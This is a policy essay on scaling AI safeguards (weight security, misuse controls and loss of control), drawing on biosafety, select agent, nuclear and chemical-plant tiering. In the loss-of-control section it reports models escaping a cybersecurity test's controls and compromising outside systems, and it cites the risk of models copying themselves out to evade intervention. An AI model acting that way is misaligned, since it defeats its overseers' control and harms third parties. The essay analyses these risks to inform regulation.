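# Scaling Security, Misuse and Existential-Risk Safeguards to the Capability of Frontier AI Models

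## Three kinds of safeguard and what it means to scale them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those that run ChatGPT and Claude. Few companies can build them. Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) counts five to ten in the United States and puts the cost of such systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Legislators, researchers and the companies themselves disagree about what a developer should have to do before it trains, uses or releases a frontier model. One recurring proposal is to set stricter requirements for more capable models. A developer whose model could help someone build a biological weapon, or could act against the developer's wishes, would have to do much more than the developer of a weak model. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy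 proposal, states the principle as "the more dangerous the AI, the stronger the safeguards". It borrows from biosafety levels, which already tie laboratory precautions to the danger of the pathogen.

The case for scaling safeguards rests on how much models differ in the harm they could do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the white paper that set out much of the idea, compares a chatbot that can answer elementary-school biology questions with an assistant that can design a new pathogen and order its manufacture on its own, which could cause a COVID-level pandemic. It recommends that the assistant not be released, that it be protected from theft, and perhaps that it be deleted. Applying the same rules to the chatbot would eliminate a harmless product, and probably also small firms that could never afford to comply. A rule written for the chatbot would not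 prevent the assistant's release. A compromise would still cost the chatbot's developer too much without adequately controlling the assistant.

Some people would regulate how AI is used instead of how it is developed, leaving developers free to experiment. Anderljung and colleagues object that dangerous users, such as criminal groups and hostile governments, mostly don't answer to regulators the way hospitals and banks do. That means a rule that starts with the user comes too late for the worst cases.

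### Thieves, users and the model itself

Protecting model weights means preventing theft of the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Training a model costs far more than running it, so theft gives the capability to people who could not have built it themselves. A basic measure is to limit which employees and machines can access the files. RAND, a US research institute, grades this kind of protection from SL1 to SL5 by how capable an attacker it can withstand. Protection must start during training, when developers already save working copies, and Anderljung and colleagues point out that weights can be stolen before any release. Leaked weights also spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers the weights of its LLaMA model on application, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

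Misuse safeguards deal with people who use the model through the access its developer provides. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sorts current practice into five measures: filtering the training data, further training that shapes the model's behaviour, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before release. In monitoring, for example, the developer watches for a user who asks, step by step, how to grow a pathogen, and cuts that user off. Developers prepare some of these measures earlier, but the real test comes at release, when outsiders start using the model. This category also includes safeguards against everyday harms, although the user is then often the victim, as when a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a child.

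Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's intentions in a way that people cannot promptly correct or stop. One measure against it is to keep a working means of shutting the system down. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require this of the companies it covers, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Safeguards against loss of control have to work during training and internal use. In July 2026 OpenAI's models got past the controls of an internal cybersecurity test and compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation,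 Science and Trade Committee, lists controls on training and internal deployment among the gaps in regulation.

The safeguards depend on one another. Monitoring no longer works after a theft, because the thief runs the model on other machines. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) raises the possibility that a model might copy itself across outside servers to avoid human intervention, so the security measures that guard against theft may also have to prevent the model from copying itself out. A developer can still be strong on one safeguard and weak on another. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve company policies by an AI evaluation organisation, treats the security of weights and the safeguards at deployment as separate components.

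### The four parts of a scaled rule

A rule that scales safeguards, whether a law or a company's promise, needs four parts: a trigger that moves a developer or a model into a stricter tier, a requirement the developer must then meet, verification that the developer meets it, and a consequence if the developer does not.

A draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has shared with members of Congress includes all of them, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). In the policy framework behind the draft, the trigger is training very large models and having either more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending. Covered developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Outside evaluators would regularly review each developer and would have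 72 hours to tell the Department of Commerce about an imminent risk. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, but only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

A requirement can be strict but very weakly verified. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing rules based on computing power rely on figures that developers report themselves. It also matters whether a law requires developers to have a good safety plan or only to publish one. ARI, an advocacy group that wants a federal law, claims that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. Adequacy is the right thing to look for in a statute, but the claim seems too broad for Europe, where the AI Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and mitigate systemic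 risks.

### Compute, capability, revenue and reach

Regulators have mostly used training compute as the trigger, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, performed in training a model. One multiplication, for example, is one FLOP. The EU's AI Act uses a figure of 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used 10^26 FLOP, as did later US bills. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach 10^25 FLOP in about twelve days and 10^26 in just under four months.

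Compute's main advantage is that a developer can know the figure before training starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that capabilities often become apparent only after training, or even after release. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, adds that compute is fairly easy to measure and tracks capability closely within a given type of model, and that using it spares small developers, who cannot afford large training runs.

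But compute is only loosely linked to danger, so a fixed threshold can cover too few models or too many. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of FLOP, so dangerous models can fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, the compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. At that pace it grows tenfold in under two years, and the threshold starts to cover models that are no longer near the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite o1-mini as a model that a threshold would miss. This small OpenAI model from 2024 could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but it is unlikely to have reached 10^26 FLOP. It belonged to a new type of model that uses compute to "think" when a user asks a question, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing compute regime attaches an obligation to compute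 used at that stage. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether the count should include compute used to generate synthetic training data, or for a stretch of training that failed and had to be restarted.

People who favour compute thresholds also disagree on the number. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. The four that name a figure would prohibit training above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and one of them would start regulating at 10^22 FLOP.

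A capability threshold aims more directly at the danger. It names an ability, such as substantial help with a biological weapon, and stricter safeguards apply once a model has it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use such thresholds in their safety frameworks. Testing whether a model has crossed one is difficult. Bengio and colleagues warn that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model that fails in one setting may succeed in a slightly different one. In Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, says the measures are still in development and that nobody can enforce a block on models above the threshold until they exist.

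Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on the company rather than the model, using a measure such as annual spending on AI research or compute. The rule would then cover a small but capable model if a big company made it. However, a company's spending can't determine how strict the rule should be for a particular model. The trigger would also fail if dangerous models became cheap to build, and Anderljung and colleagues list the high cost of training among the assumptions their own scheme partly depends on.

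Reach, meaning the number of users, is a good trigger for safeguards against everyday harms, since a flawed chatbot hurts more people the more people use it, but a poor one for safeguards against loss of control. A model that only its developer's staff can run has no outside users or customer revenue, yet it may be the most capable model in existence. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes how Utah's HB 286, which died in the state senate in 2026, attached different duties to different triggers. The bill would have covered developers that trained models using more than 10^26 operations, and those with revenue of $500 million a year would have had the heaviest duties, including a public safety plan. These large developers would also have needed a child protection plan for chatbots with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably access.

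Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, use compute first, as a filter to pick out the models worth examining, and then capability as the key trigger for extra safeguards. This is probably the best available arrangement, but a small, capable model that falls below the compute threshold may never be tested.

### Hazard and risk

Hazard is the worst harm a model could do. Risk is how likely harm is, and how severe it would be, given the safeguards in place. A model that can help design a pathogen poses the same hazard on a guarded server as on a public website, but the risk is very different. The simplest way to calculate risk is to multiply likelihood by severity, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths counts the same as a hundred certain deaths. For this reason, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns against dismissing unlikely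 events. It concentrates on loss of control because the harm could be as severe as human extinction.

Other industries put limits on risk itself. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues think a limit like this is in theory the ideal trigger for AI as well, since it sets the acceptable level of harm. They don't recommend relying on it yet. Estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and a company that must stay under a limit has a reason to estimate low. They recommend using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and then basing decisions mainly on capability.

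Another reason to keep hazard and risk apart is that if the tier depended on the risk remaining after safeguards, a well-protected model would drop to a lower tier, where weaker requirements would let the developer remove the protection. It makes more sense to set the tier by hazard and use risk to judge whether the safeguards in that tier are enough. Hazard can also change when nobody touches the model. Anderljung and colleagues count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk of harm over what people could do without it, so the same model may be less hazardous once the information it provides is easy to find elsewhere.

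### Where the idea comes from

The 2023 white paper, by 24 authors from universities, think tanks and companies, gives three reasons why frontier models need their own rules: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and models spread fast. It proposes that regulators and experts develop safety standards, that reporting duties, audits and whistleblower protection show regulators what developers are doing, and that regulators enforce compliance, with licensing for the highest-risk activities as the strictest measure. These three building blocks correspond roughly to requirement, verification and consequence. The paper does not settle which models the rules should cover. An appendix suggests a threshold of 10^26 FLOP as one option, which could fall as algorithms improve, but says that none of the approaches it describes seems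 fully satisfying.

The paper also sketched a scale for release:

| Assessed risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| No severe risk | Release without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | Restrict transfer of the weights to high-risk parties and monitor closely, for example for 12 months |
| Severe risks, but some safe uses | Check who the users are, restrict further training of the model by customers, and monitor strictly |
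| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reduce with enough confidence | Do not release; secure the model from theft and consider deleting it |

This scale mostly covers misuse. Only the last row explicitly mentions protection from theft, although *Frontier AI Regulation* elsewhere suggests making it a condition of a licence to develop. Some of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which would have had to follow the rules. In a summary with the same title, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager call the suspicion of industry bias healthy.

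In a paper published in *Science* in May 2024, Bengio and colleagues proposed strict requirements that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capability milestones and relax if progress slowed. The appeal is partly political, because people who expect slow progress can accept a severe rule that they think won't apply for a long time. Small, predictable models would face few bureaucratic hurdles. For exceptionally capable models, governments would have to be ready to license development, halt it, and require security that can withstand state-level hackers. Developers would bear the burden of proof and would have to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This partly makes up for the weakness of testing, because regulators would no longer presume that a model is safe just because tests found no problems.

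Since then, the European Union has passed its AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. The US Congress has not followed. On 2 December 2026, Keith (2026) still described an "absence of comprehensive federal legislation" in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

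## Laboratory biosafety levels and the select agent rules

Biosafety levels are a four-step scale of precautions for laboratories that work with microorganisms and toxins. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) describe them in a joint manual, first published in 1984. Separate federal rules, the select agent regulations, cover the pathogens and toxins that pose the most severe threats. Biosafety aims to prevent accidents, such as a technician breathing in a bacterium, while biosecurity aims to prevent theft and deliberate misuse. People who propose tiers for AI usually cite the biosafety levels, but the select agent rules are probably the closer match for a law on frontier models, because they require registration and are enforced through inspections and penalties.

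### The four levels

Biosafety level 1 (BSL-1) is for organisms that don't consistently cause disease in healthy adults. The University of Rhode Island's *Standard and Special Microbiological Practices SOP* (2023) gives the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* as an example. Staff follow ordinary good practice, and the room needs little more than a door, a sink for handwashing and work surfaces that are easy to clean.

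BSL-2 is for organisms that cause human disease, for example when a worker is injured by a contaminated needle or swallows the organism. Cleveland State University's *Biosafety Level 2* lists three main additions: staff have specific training and expert supervision, the laboratory restricts access during the work, and staff use a safety cabinet or similar equipment for anything that could create splashes or aerosols (fine airborne droplets). The cabinet is a ventilated enclosure that keeps the organism away from the worker's face. North Dakota State University's *Summary of Recommended Biosafety Levels for Infectious Agents* also lists warning signs and precautions with needles.

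The main concern at BSL-3 is serious disease from inhaling the organism. Biology Notes Online, a study site, gives tuberculosis and West Nile virus as examples. Staff do all open work in a biosafety cabinet, not just the steps likely to splash. Two self-closing doors separate the laboratory from the building's corridors, and the ventilation does not recirculate exhaust air.

BSL-4 is for dangerous and exotic agents that could cause life-threatening infections through the air. Staff change clothes before entering and shower before leaving, as ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021) describes. They handle the agents in sealed cabinets or wear full-body suits with their own air supply, and the area has its own ventilation.

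Moving from BSL-1 to BSL-2 mostly changes how people work. BSL-3 and BSL-4 also require a different building, so an institution must plan and pay for the safeguards well before it takes on an organism that needs them.

### Why one organism can need two levels

Biologists rank germs in risk groups, which run from 1 to 4 as biosafety levels do, but the two scales are different. Risk groups "correlate with but do not equate to" biosafety levels, as the University of Illinois puts it. The World Health Organization (WHO) found that earlier editions of its own laboratory manual had encouraged people to confuse the two. Risk also depends on the procedure and on how competent the staff are. Drawing a sealed sample from a patient carries a very different risk from spinning a concentrated culture in a centrifuge, even if the bacterium is the same.

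The US manual therefore starts from a risk assessment of the planned work. According to ABSA International, for work with more than 10 litres of a hazardous agent, the sixth edition focuses on that assessment instead of setting requirements for four fixed levels.

### Select agents and Tier 1

eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the US government's online text of the select agent rules as of August 2026, has 44 entries for agents and toxins that threaten human health, including ricin, Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. Nobody may possess, use or transfer any of them without a certificate of registration, unless an exemption applies. A certificate covers one location, named agents and named activities, and it expires after three years at most. Anyone who has access needs government approval, which follows a security check by the Attorney General. The government can refuse people it reasonably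 suspects of, for example, involvement in terrorism or acting for a foreign power.

CDC runs the programme with the Department of Agriculture's inspection service, APHIS. Inspectors can arrive without notice and copy records. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) counted 196 inspections in 2024, and the programme denied 18 people access that year.

Thirteen of the 44 entries carry an extra mark, Tier 1. Regulators created this tier in 2012 for the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or for devastating effects on the economy, infrastructure or public confidence, as Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012) explains. A laboratory that holds one must:

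- assess for itself whether each person is suitable before granting access, and keep monitoring them afterwards, with colleagues reporting any concerns
- brief staff every year on insider threats
- put at least three security barriers in front of the agent, with an intrusion alarm
- make sure that guards or police can arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, or build barriers that hold an intruder until they do

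Smallpox effectively has its own tier. Staff who handle it unescorted need a Top Secret clearance, and the site needs a fourth barrier, a perimeter fence and round-the-clock guards.

Nearly all of these duties concern people, doors and alarms, and the only Tier 1 addition to biosafety is a health programme for staff. A pathogen's biosafety level therefore does not always match its select agent status. Tuberculosis and West Nile virus call for BSL-3 but are not among the 44 entries, probably because they would make poor weapons. Anthrax is Tier 1, yet laboratories do some work with it at BSL-2.

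A biosafety level depends on the risk of a particular piece of work, while a select agent tier depends mostly on the hazard of the organism. The select agent list sets the tier, and the laboratory then bases its security plan on an assessment of its own site and intended use. The same approach would suit AI models, with the tier set mostly by the model's hazard and the security plan based on where and how the model will be used.

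### Guidance and law

Biosafety levels are defined in CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which is guidance rather than law. Its foreword describes it as advisory and "not intended to be a regulatory document". Potts, in slides with the same title, writes that "there are no BMBL police".

Much of the enforcement depends on funding. NIH requires grant recipients to follow its biosafety guidelines for genetic engineering, so an institution that ignores them risks losing its funding. According to a comparison by NIH (2026), each institution must register a biosafety committee, and the rules for reporting accidents get stricter at higher biosafety levels. An institution has 30 days to report a significant problem, but must tell NIH immediately about an overt exposure at BSL-2, or even a potential exposure at BSL-3 or BSL-4. The committee is part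 of the institution it oversees. At LBNL, a US national laboratory, it reviews the proposed work and assesses the containment level, the facilities and the staff's expertise.

The guidelines bind only institutions that NIH supports, and only for research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. On 19 August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy on all biohazards, with comments open until 19 October. Institutions would have to give a written assurance of compliance, which NIH would approve for four years at a time. The policy would still not cover laboratories without NIH support. A funding condition would have little effect on an AI developer funded by private investment, so the biosafety method of enforcement is a poor model for AI.

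The select agent rules bind universities, companies and government agencies alike, and they make biosafety compulsory for the agents on the list. Each laboratory needs a written plan with sufficient containment for the agent, and it should consider the manual when writing one. If a laboratory falls short, the government can suspend or revoke its registration, and it must then immediately stop all use of the agents concerned. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services can also impose civil fines. The Federal Select Agent Program's archived guide, *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, sorts example violations into low, moderate and serious, and some findings can stop work at once.

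It is harder to establish how often violations lead to fines. *Select Agent Program*, a weak source because it is a copy of a Wikipedia article, reports testimony from an official in the inspector general's office. According to that testimony, CDC had referred 68 cases since 2002, the office had found violations in 30 of them, and no federal agency had paid a fine.

### Anthrax in two laboratories

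The biosafety level can depend on the work as well as the organism. For the anthrax bacterium, *Safety Training for Biological Threat Agents*, one laboratory's training document, assigns BSL-2 to clinical specimens and BSL-3 to cultures. A footnote in Florida State University's *Biological Agents and Associated Biosafety Levels* also raises anthrax by one level for riskier work. The security duties in the table come from the federal rules.

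| | Hospital laboratory, diagnosis | Research laboratory, large-scale culture |
|---|---|---|
| Biosafety level | BSL-2 for the specimen | BSL-3; above 10 litres, a risk assessment shapes the containment |
| Permission | No registration, if it meets the conditions below | Registration before it obtains the bacterium |
| Staff | No federal security check | Federal security check, plus the laboratory's own suitability assessment and monitoring |
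| Physical security | Secure the sample against theft, loss or release | Three barriers, intrusion alarm, and a 15-minute response or barriers that hold until help arrives |
| How long it may keep the bacterium | Seven days after identifying it, then destroy it or transfer it to a registered laboratory | As long as it stays registered |
| Reporting | Report the identification immediately | Report any theft, loss or release immediately |

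The difference in security comes from the diagnostic exemption rather than the volume. A research laboratory with one vial in a freezer has the same Tier 1 duties as one with a full fermenter, since a thief could grow more from the vial. The rules set threshold amounts for toxins, because toxins don't reproduce. For example, a researcher who never holds more than 1 milligram of botulinum toxin is exempt from most of the rules. Model weights are like the vial, because a thief needs only one copy.

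Small differences in the organism can also change the tier. The Pasteur strain of anthrax is on the list but not in Tier 1. A laboratory can apply to have a weakened strain taken off the list, but the rules apply again if anyone restores its virulence. An AI rule could use a similar clause for a model that someone retrains to remove its safeguards.

### The CDC anthrax incident of June 2014

On 5 June 2014, a scientist working under BSL-3 conditions at CDC's Atlanta campus prepared extracts from eight bacterial select agents, including anthrax. The extracts were for testing a rapid method of identifying bacteria, according to CDC's *Report on the potential exposure to anthrax*. The anthrax samples then went to BSL-2 laboratories on the same campus, as CIDRAP's *CDC probes anthrax exposure at its research labs* reported. Three of these laboratories were not equipped for live anthrax, and their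 staff believed the bacteria were dead, according to PBS's *As many as 75 scientists exposed to anthrax bacteria, CDC says* (2014). But the procedure used to kill the bacteria might not have worked.

CDC first identified about 75 employees for monitoring and preventive treatment, then 84. CIDRAP's *CDC scales back risk group in anthrax lab breach* dates the possible exposure to between 6 and 13 June and reports that surface tests in the affected areas found no anthrax. According to MLO's *CDC releases report on anthrax incident* (2014), CDC concluded in July that exposure was extremely unlikely but not impossible, and nobody had fallen ill.

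BSL-2 would have been adequate for the harmless material that the receiving laboratories thought they had. But someone had classified a dangerous sample as safe too early, so every safeguard after that was too weak. Capability thresholds for AI can fail in the same way if a developer wrongly concludes that a model is below them.

Regulators amended the rules in January 2017, and the rules now include inactivation requirements that address this weakness. A laboratory can treat a killed select agent as exempt only if it used a procedure it has validated with data and confirmed by testing that nothing in the material is still alive. It must review the procedure every year and investigate any failure. A certificate signed by the lead scientist must accompany the material whenever it moves to another laboratory.

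Other gaps have taken longer to close. A January 2024 proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would require checks that BSL-3 facilities work as designed and reports when someone discovers select agents, but the rules in force in August 2026 contained neither requirement. Removing agents from the list was faster. A December 2024 rule (Federal Register, 2024) removed three species of *Brucella* bacteria from 16 January 2025.

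### What AI proposals can copy

The biosafety levels are an attractive model for AI policy because there are only a few tiers, each with safeguards that a developer can look up and prepare in advance, and the strictest apply to very few organisations. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on them, and a 2026 proposal for US policy uses a similar hazard scale. The select agent rules add features that AI proposals could also use, such as security checks on staff, unannounced inspections and a power to stop work.

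But these regimes rely on knowing what the hazard is before it arrives. CDC or APHIS must authorise the transfer of a select agent in advance, and the recipient's certificate must already cover that agent. The laboratory can therefore have the right building, staff and alarms ready before delivery. An AI developer, by contrast, often learns what a model can do only after training, when the weights already exist and employees may be using them.

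Biology has the same problem when scientists create or discover something new. A hospital laboratory doesn't know it has anthrax until it tests the sample, so the rules set a short deadline afterward instead of requiring registration beforehand. A similar rule for AI would require a developer that finds an unexpected dangerous ability to report it immediately, secure the weights, and within days either meet the stricter tier's requirements or delete the model. This rule seems easier to apply to AI than the biosafety levels, although a laboratory can identify anthrax far more reliably than a developer can rule out a dangerous ability.

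Regulators have to judge experiments that might make a pathogen more dangerous before anyone knows the result. The select agent rules require prior approval for a few named experiments, such as giving an agent resistance to a drug when that could make the disease harder to control. In July 2026 the US government went further with a policy on federally funded research. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes the policy as a shift from a list of pathogens to a test based on outcomes. The policy can apply to work with any biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing, for instance, a more transmissible agent with serious consequences for society. Institutions that violate the policy can lose their funding and become ineligible for up to five years.

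A capability threshold for AI also has to describe outcomes, because nobody can list dangerous models that do not exist yet, but such a description is less precise than a list. Even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the vague wording of the new U.S. policy on risky pathogen research will make it less clear which studies the government will fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

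## Nuclear material categories and chemical plant tiers

Nuclear regulators can usually measure the hazard from plutonium or enriched uranium before the material reaches a site, because the danger depends largely on its type and amount. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites in the United States, sorts these materials into three categories and requires more protection for the more dangerous ones. The NRC's *Physical Security Requirements for Facilities With Category II Quantities* describes the categories as "commensurate with the risk to public health and safety". Under this graded approach, the strictness of the controls should match the size of the hazard. The Department of Energy applies the same approach to accidents at its own sites. Until 2023, the Department of Homeland Security applied it to chemical plants, which it sorted into four tiers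 but allowed to choose their own security methods.

### Turning a hazard into grams

The materials of most concern are uranium-235, uranium-233 and plutonium, which can fuel a nuclear bomb. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. Under eCFR's *§ 73.2 Definitions*, current to July 2026, uranium-235 counts as "strategic special nuclear material" only if the uranium is enriched to 20 percent or more. Uranium-233 and plutonium always count. The regulation then adds them up:

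grams = (grams of uranium-235) + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

A total of 5,000 grams or more is a "formula quantity" and belongs in Category I, the strictest. Plutonium is multiplied by 2.5 because a bomb needs less of it than uranium. Two kilograms of plutonium alone is therefore enough for Category I, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's summary of the categories.

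Suppose two laboratories each hold 3,000 grams of uranium enriched to 80 percent, which contains 2,400 grams of uranium-235. They differ only in how much plutonium they have.

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | 2,400 g | 2,400 g |
| Plutonium | 1,000 g | 1,050 g |
| Plutonium × 2.5 | 2,500 g | 2,625 g |
| Total | 4,900 g | 5,025 g |
| Category | II | I |

The extra 50 grams of plutonium, about 2.5 cubic centimetres of metal, puts Laboratory B in the category that requires an armed response team.

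The formula for the lower boundary of Category II uses a factor of 2 instead of 2.5. A site is in Category II if that sum exceeds 1,000 grams, or if it has more than 1,000 grams of strategic uranium-235 or more than 500 grams of either of the other two materials. Laboratory A's sum is 4,400 grams, which puts it well inside Category II. Category III starts above 15 grams.

Uranium enriched to at least 10 but less than 20 percent never reaches Category I, no matter how much a site holds, and enters Category II at 10,000 grams of uranium-235. If Laboratory B's uranium were enriched to 19 percent, its uranium-235 would no longer count in the Category I formula, the total would fall to 2,625 grams, and the laboratory would be in Category II.

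### What each category requires

eCFR's *§ 73.67 Licensee fixed site and in-transit requirements for the physical protection* sets the protection requirements for Categories II and III, and eCFR's *§ 73.46 Fixed site physical protection systems, subsystems, components, and procedures* sets most of those for Category I.

| Category | Main protection at a fixed site |
|---|---|
| III | An area with controlled access; an intrusion alarm or other monitoring; a watchman or outside force that responds; written procedures for a theft |
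| II | The above, plus lighting, a vault-type room or approved cabinet, screening of staff, badges and locks, escorts for visitors, at least one watchman per shift, and random searches of vehicles and packages that leave |
| I | At least three physical barriers, vaults for material that could go directly into a bomb, at least two people present in material areas, searches of people entering for guns and explosives, an armed response team, and regular exercises |

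Very few sites face the strictest rules. Only two commercial plants in the United States have Category I licences.

A site can lower its obligations by spreading material across several buildings. If it holds a Category II amount in total, it can apply the Category III rules to any building that holds no more than a Category III amount. This makes sense for uranium because a thief who breaks into one building gets only what is there. The same rule would fail for an AI developer that kept a complete copy of its model weights in each building, since a thief would need to break into only one.

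The NRC can order a shipper to delay a Category II shipment if several could be in transit at once and would together make a formula quantity. A compute threshold needs a similar rule for combined amounts. Otherwise, a developer could split one training run into two that each fall below the threshold.

The Category II and III rules don't apply to material mixed with other radioactive substances if the radiation a metre away exceeds 1 gray per hour, because such material is hard to steal. Someone who stood at that distance unshielded for several hours could receive a fatal dose.

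### The attacker a site must withstand

The NRC sets how strong a site's barriers must be by using a design basis threat, a stated attacker that the site must be able to withstand. The opening section of the security regulations, on eCFR, has separate threats for sabotage and theft. In outline, the attackers are well trained, armed and willing to die, and they may have help from an insider. They may also use a vehicle bomb or a cyberattack. The NRC keeps details such as the number of attackers secret.

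Because the rules specify an attacker, the other requirements can be measured. A Category I vault, for example, must resist that attacker until responders able to defeat the attacker arrive. Every shift of guards must take part in an exercise at least every four months, and a third of the exercises are "force-on-force", with a mock attack. The NRC observes one force-on-force exercise each year. An AI regulator could hire people to try to steal a developer's weights, which would probably reveal more than reading the developer's security policy.

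The design basis threat focuses on non-state groups, and power plant owners don't have to defend against enemy states, the strongest attackers. Owners can reasonably leave that to the armed forces. AI developers have less reason to do so, because foreign intelligence services are among the most likely to steal model weights. RAND's security levels, which are also based on the attacker, include these services.

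The NRC relies heavily on resident inspectors, which it has used since the late 1970s, for everyday checks at nuclear power plants. They are government employees who work full time at the plant, normally at least two per site. They can walk into most areas without notice, look at records and watch operators at work. The NRC limits their time at one plant, usually to seven years, so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. Some recent proposals would place examiners inside AI companies in a similar way.

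### Hazard categories for accidents

The material categories are about theft. A site also needs protection against fires, spills and other accidents, and here a small amount of a very radioactive substance can matter more than a large amount of uranium. The Department of Energy, which owns the US nuclear weapons laboratories and production sites, therefore sorts its nuclear facilities by how far serious harm could spread:

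- Hazard Category 1: beyond the site boundary. This category consists mainly of large reactors.
- Hazard Category 2: across the site, beyond the immediate area.
- Hazard Category 3: only in the immediate area.

For Categories 2 and 3, a department standard, DOE-STD-1027, gives a threshold quantity for each radioactive isotope. Most facilities hold several isotopes, so the operator divides the amount of each by its threshold and adds up the results:

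sum of ratios = (amount of isotope 1 ÷ its threshold) + (amount of isotope 2 ÷ its threshold) + ...

If the sum is more than 1, the facility is in that category. A building with 60 percent of the Category 2 threshold for one isotope and 50 percent for another has a sum of 1.1, so it is in Category 2 even though neither isotope would put it there alone. An AI rule with a separate threshold for each capability would miss a model that came close to several thresholds without reaching any. But it's much harder to say whether dangerous capabilities add up, because help with a pathogen and help with a cyberattack have no common unit as radiation doses do.

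The operator has to assume an accident in which protective systems such as filters don't reduce the release, so good safeguards don't lower a building's category.

The category determines how detailed the safety analysis must be. For each facility in Categories 1 to 3, the contractor that runs it must write a documented safety analysis, which sets out what could go wrong, how bad it would be and which controls prevent it, and the department must approve it. A Category 3 facility can often use a fairly simple, mostly qualitative analysis. In Category 2, the contractor usually has to calculate the radiation doses from the worst accidents and show which equipment limits them. Category 1 requires the most detail. Facilities below Category 3 don't need this analysis. A documented safety analysis is close to what AI researchers call a safety case, and requiring less detail for less capable models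 would spare the developer of a fairly weak model from writing hundreds of pages.

Even these thresholds depend on judgement. The Category 3 threshold for plutonium-239 was 8.4 grams in the 1990s version of the standard. Later guidance, which used newer data on radiation doses, raised it to 38.6 grams, so a laboratory could hold more than four times as much plutonium before entering Category 3.

### The chemical plant programme

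The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) were meant to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or releasing them at the plant. Congress authorised the programme in 2006, and the Department of Homeland Security issued the rules in 2007. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, later ran the programme.

The trigger had two stages. The department listed more than 300 chemicals, with a threshold amount for each, and any plant that reached a threshold had to report. Officials then assessed how likely an attack was and how much harm it could do, and either placed the plant in one of four tiers, with tier 1 the highest risk, or left it untiered. Tens of thousands of sites reported over the years, but only about 3,200 were in a tier when the programme ended. Koessler and colleagues suggest the same two-stage approach for AI, with compute as the first stage and capability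 as the second.

Plants in a tier had to meet 18 performance standards, such as controlling access, preventing theft and checking the backgrounds of staff. Each standard described a result, which plants in higher tiers had to achieve with more certainty. The law did not let the department reject a security plan for lacking a particular measure, so one plant could build a stronger fence while another hired guards or improved its cameras. A plant could also get rid of the chemical and leave the programme. Inspectors checked whether a plant followed its approved plan, and the department could fine a plant or order it to stop operating.

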